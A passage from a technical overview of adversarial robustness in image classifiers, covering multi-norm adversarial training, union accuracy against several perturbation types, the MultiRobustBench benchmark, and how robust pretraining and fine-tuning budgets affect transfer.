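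Training on several norms gave a union score nearly twice the best from the other methods. The perceptual network has a different design from the rest, so its lower score may not be entirely due to its training. Fog was an exception to the general pattern, since every network trained on norms was less accurate under it than the ordinary network. Average accuracy can also hide much of a network's weakness. The union column shows that an attacker free to choose among these eight types can fool the E-AT network on 84% of images.

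MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a benchmark for comparing defences against multiple attacks.

Pretraining affects how well robustness to one perturbation type transfers to others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared 40 pretrained networks and three ways of fine-tuning them. The best combination, a large convolutional network with the TRADES loss, averaged 66% accuracy over the six tasks, with clean images and each perturbation type weighted equally. The best average was 41% when fine-tuning lasted 5 passes instead of 50, and 43% when it changed only the last layer.

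In both of those settings that need less computation, networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet took the top three places. With full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth. Starting from a robust network therefore helps most when little computing time is available.

On the two tasks where the best network kept more than 80% accuracy under every perturbation type, its union accuracy over the three norms must be above 40%. It could be as high as the lowest of the separate scores, but those scores alone don't determine its exact value.
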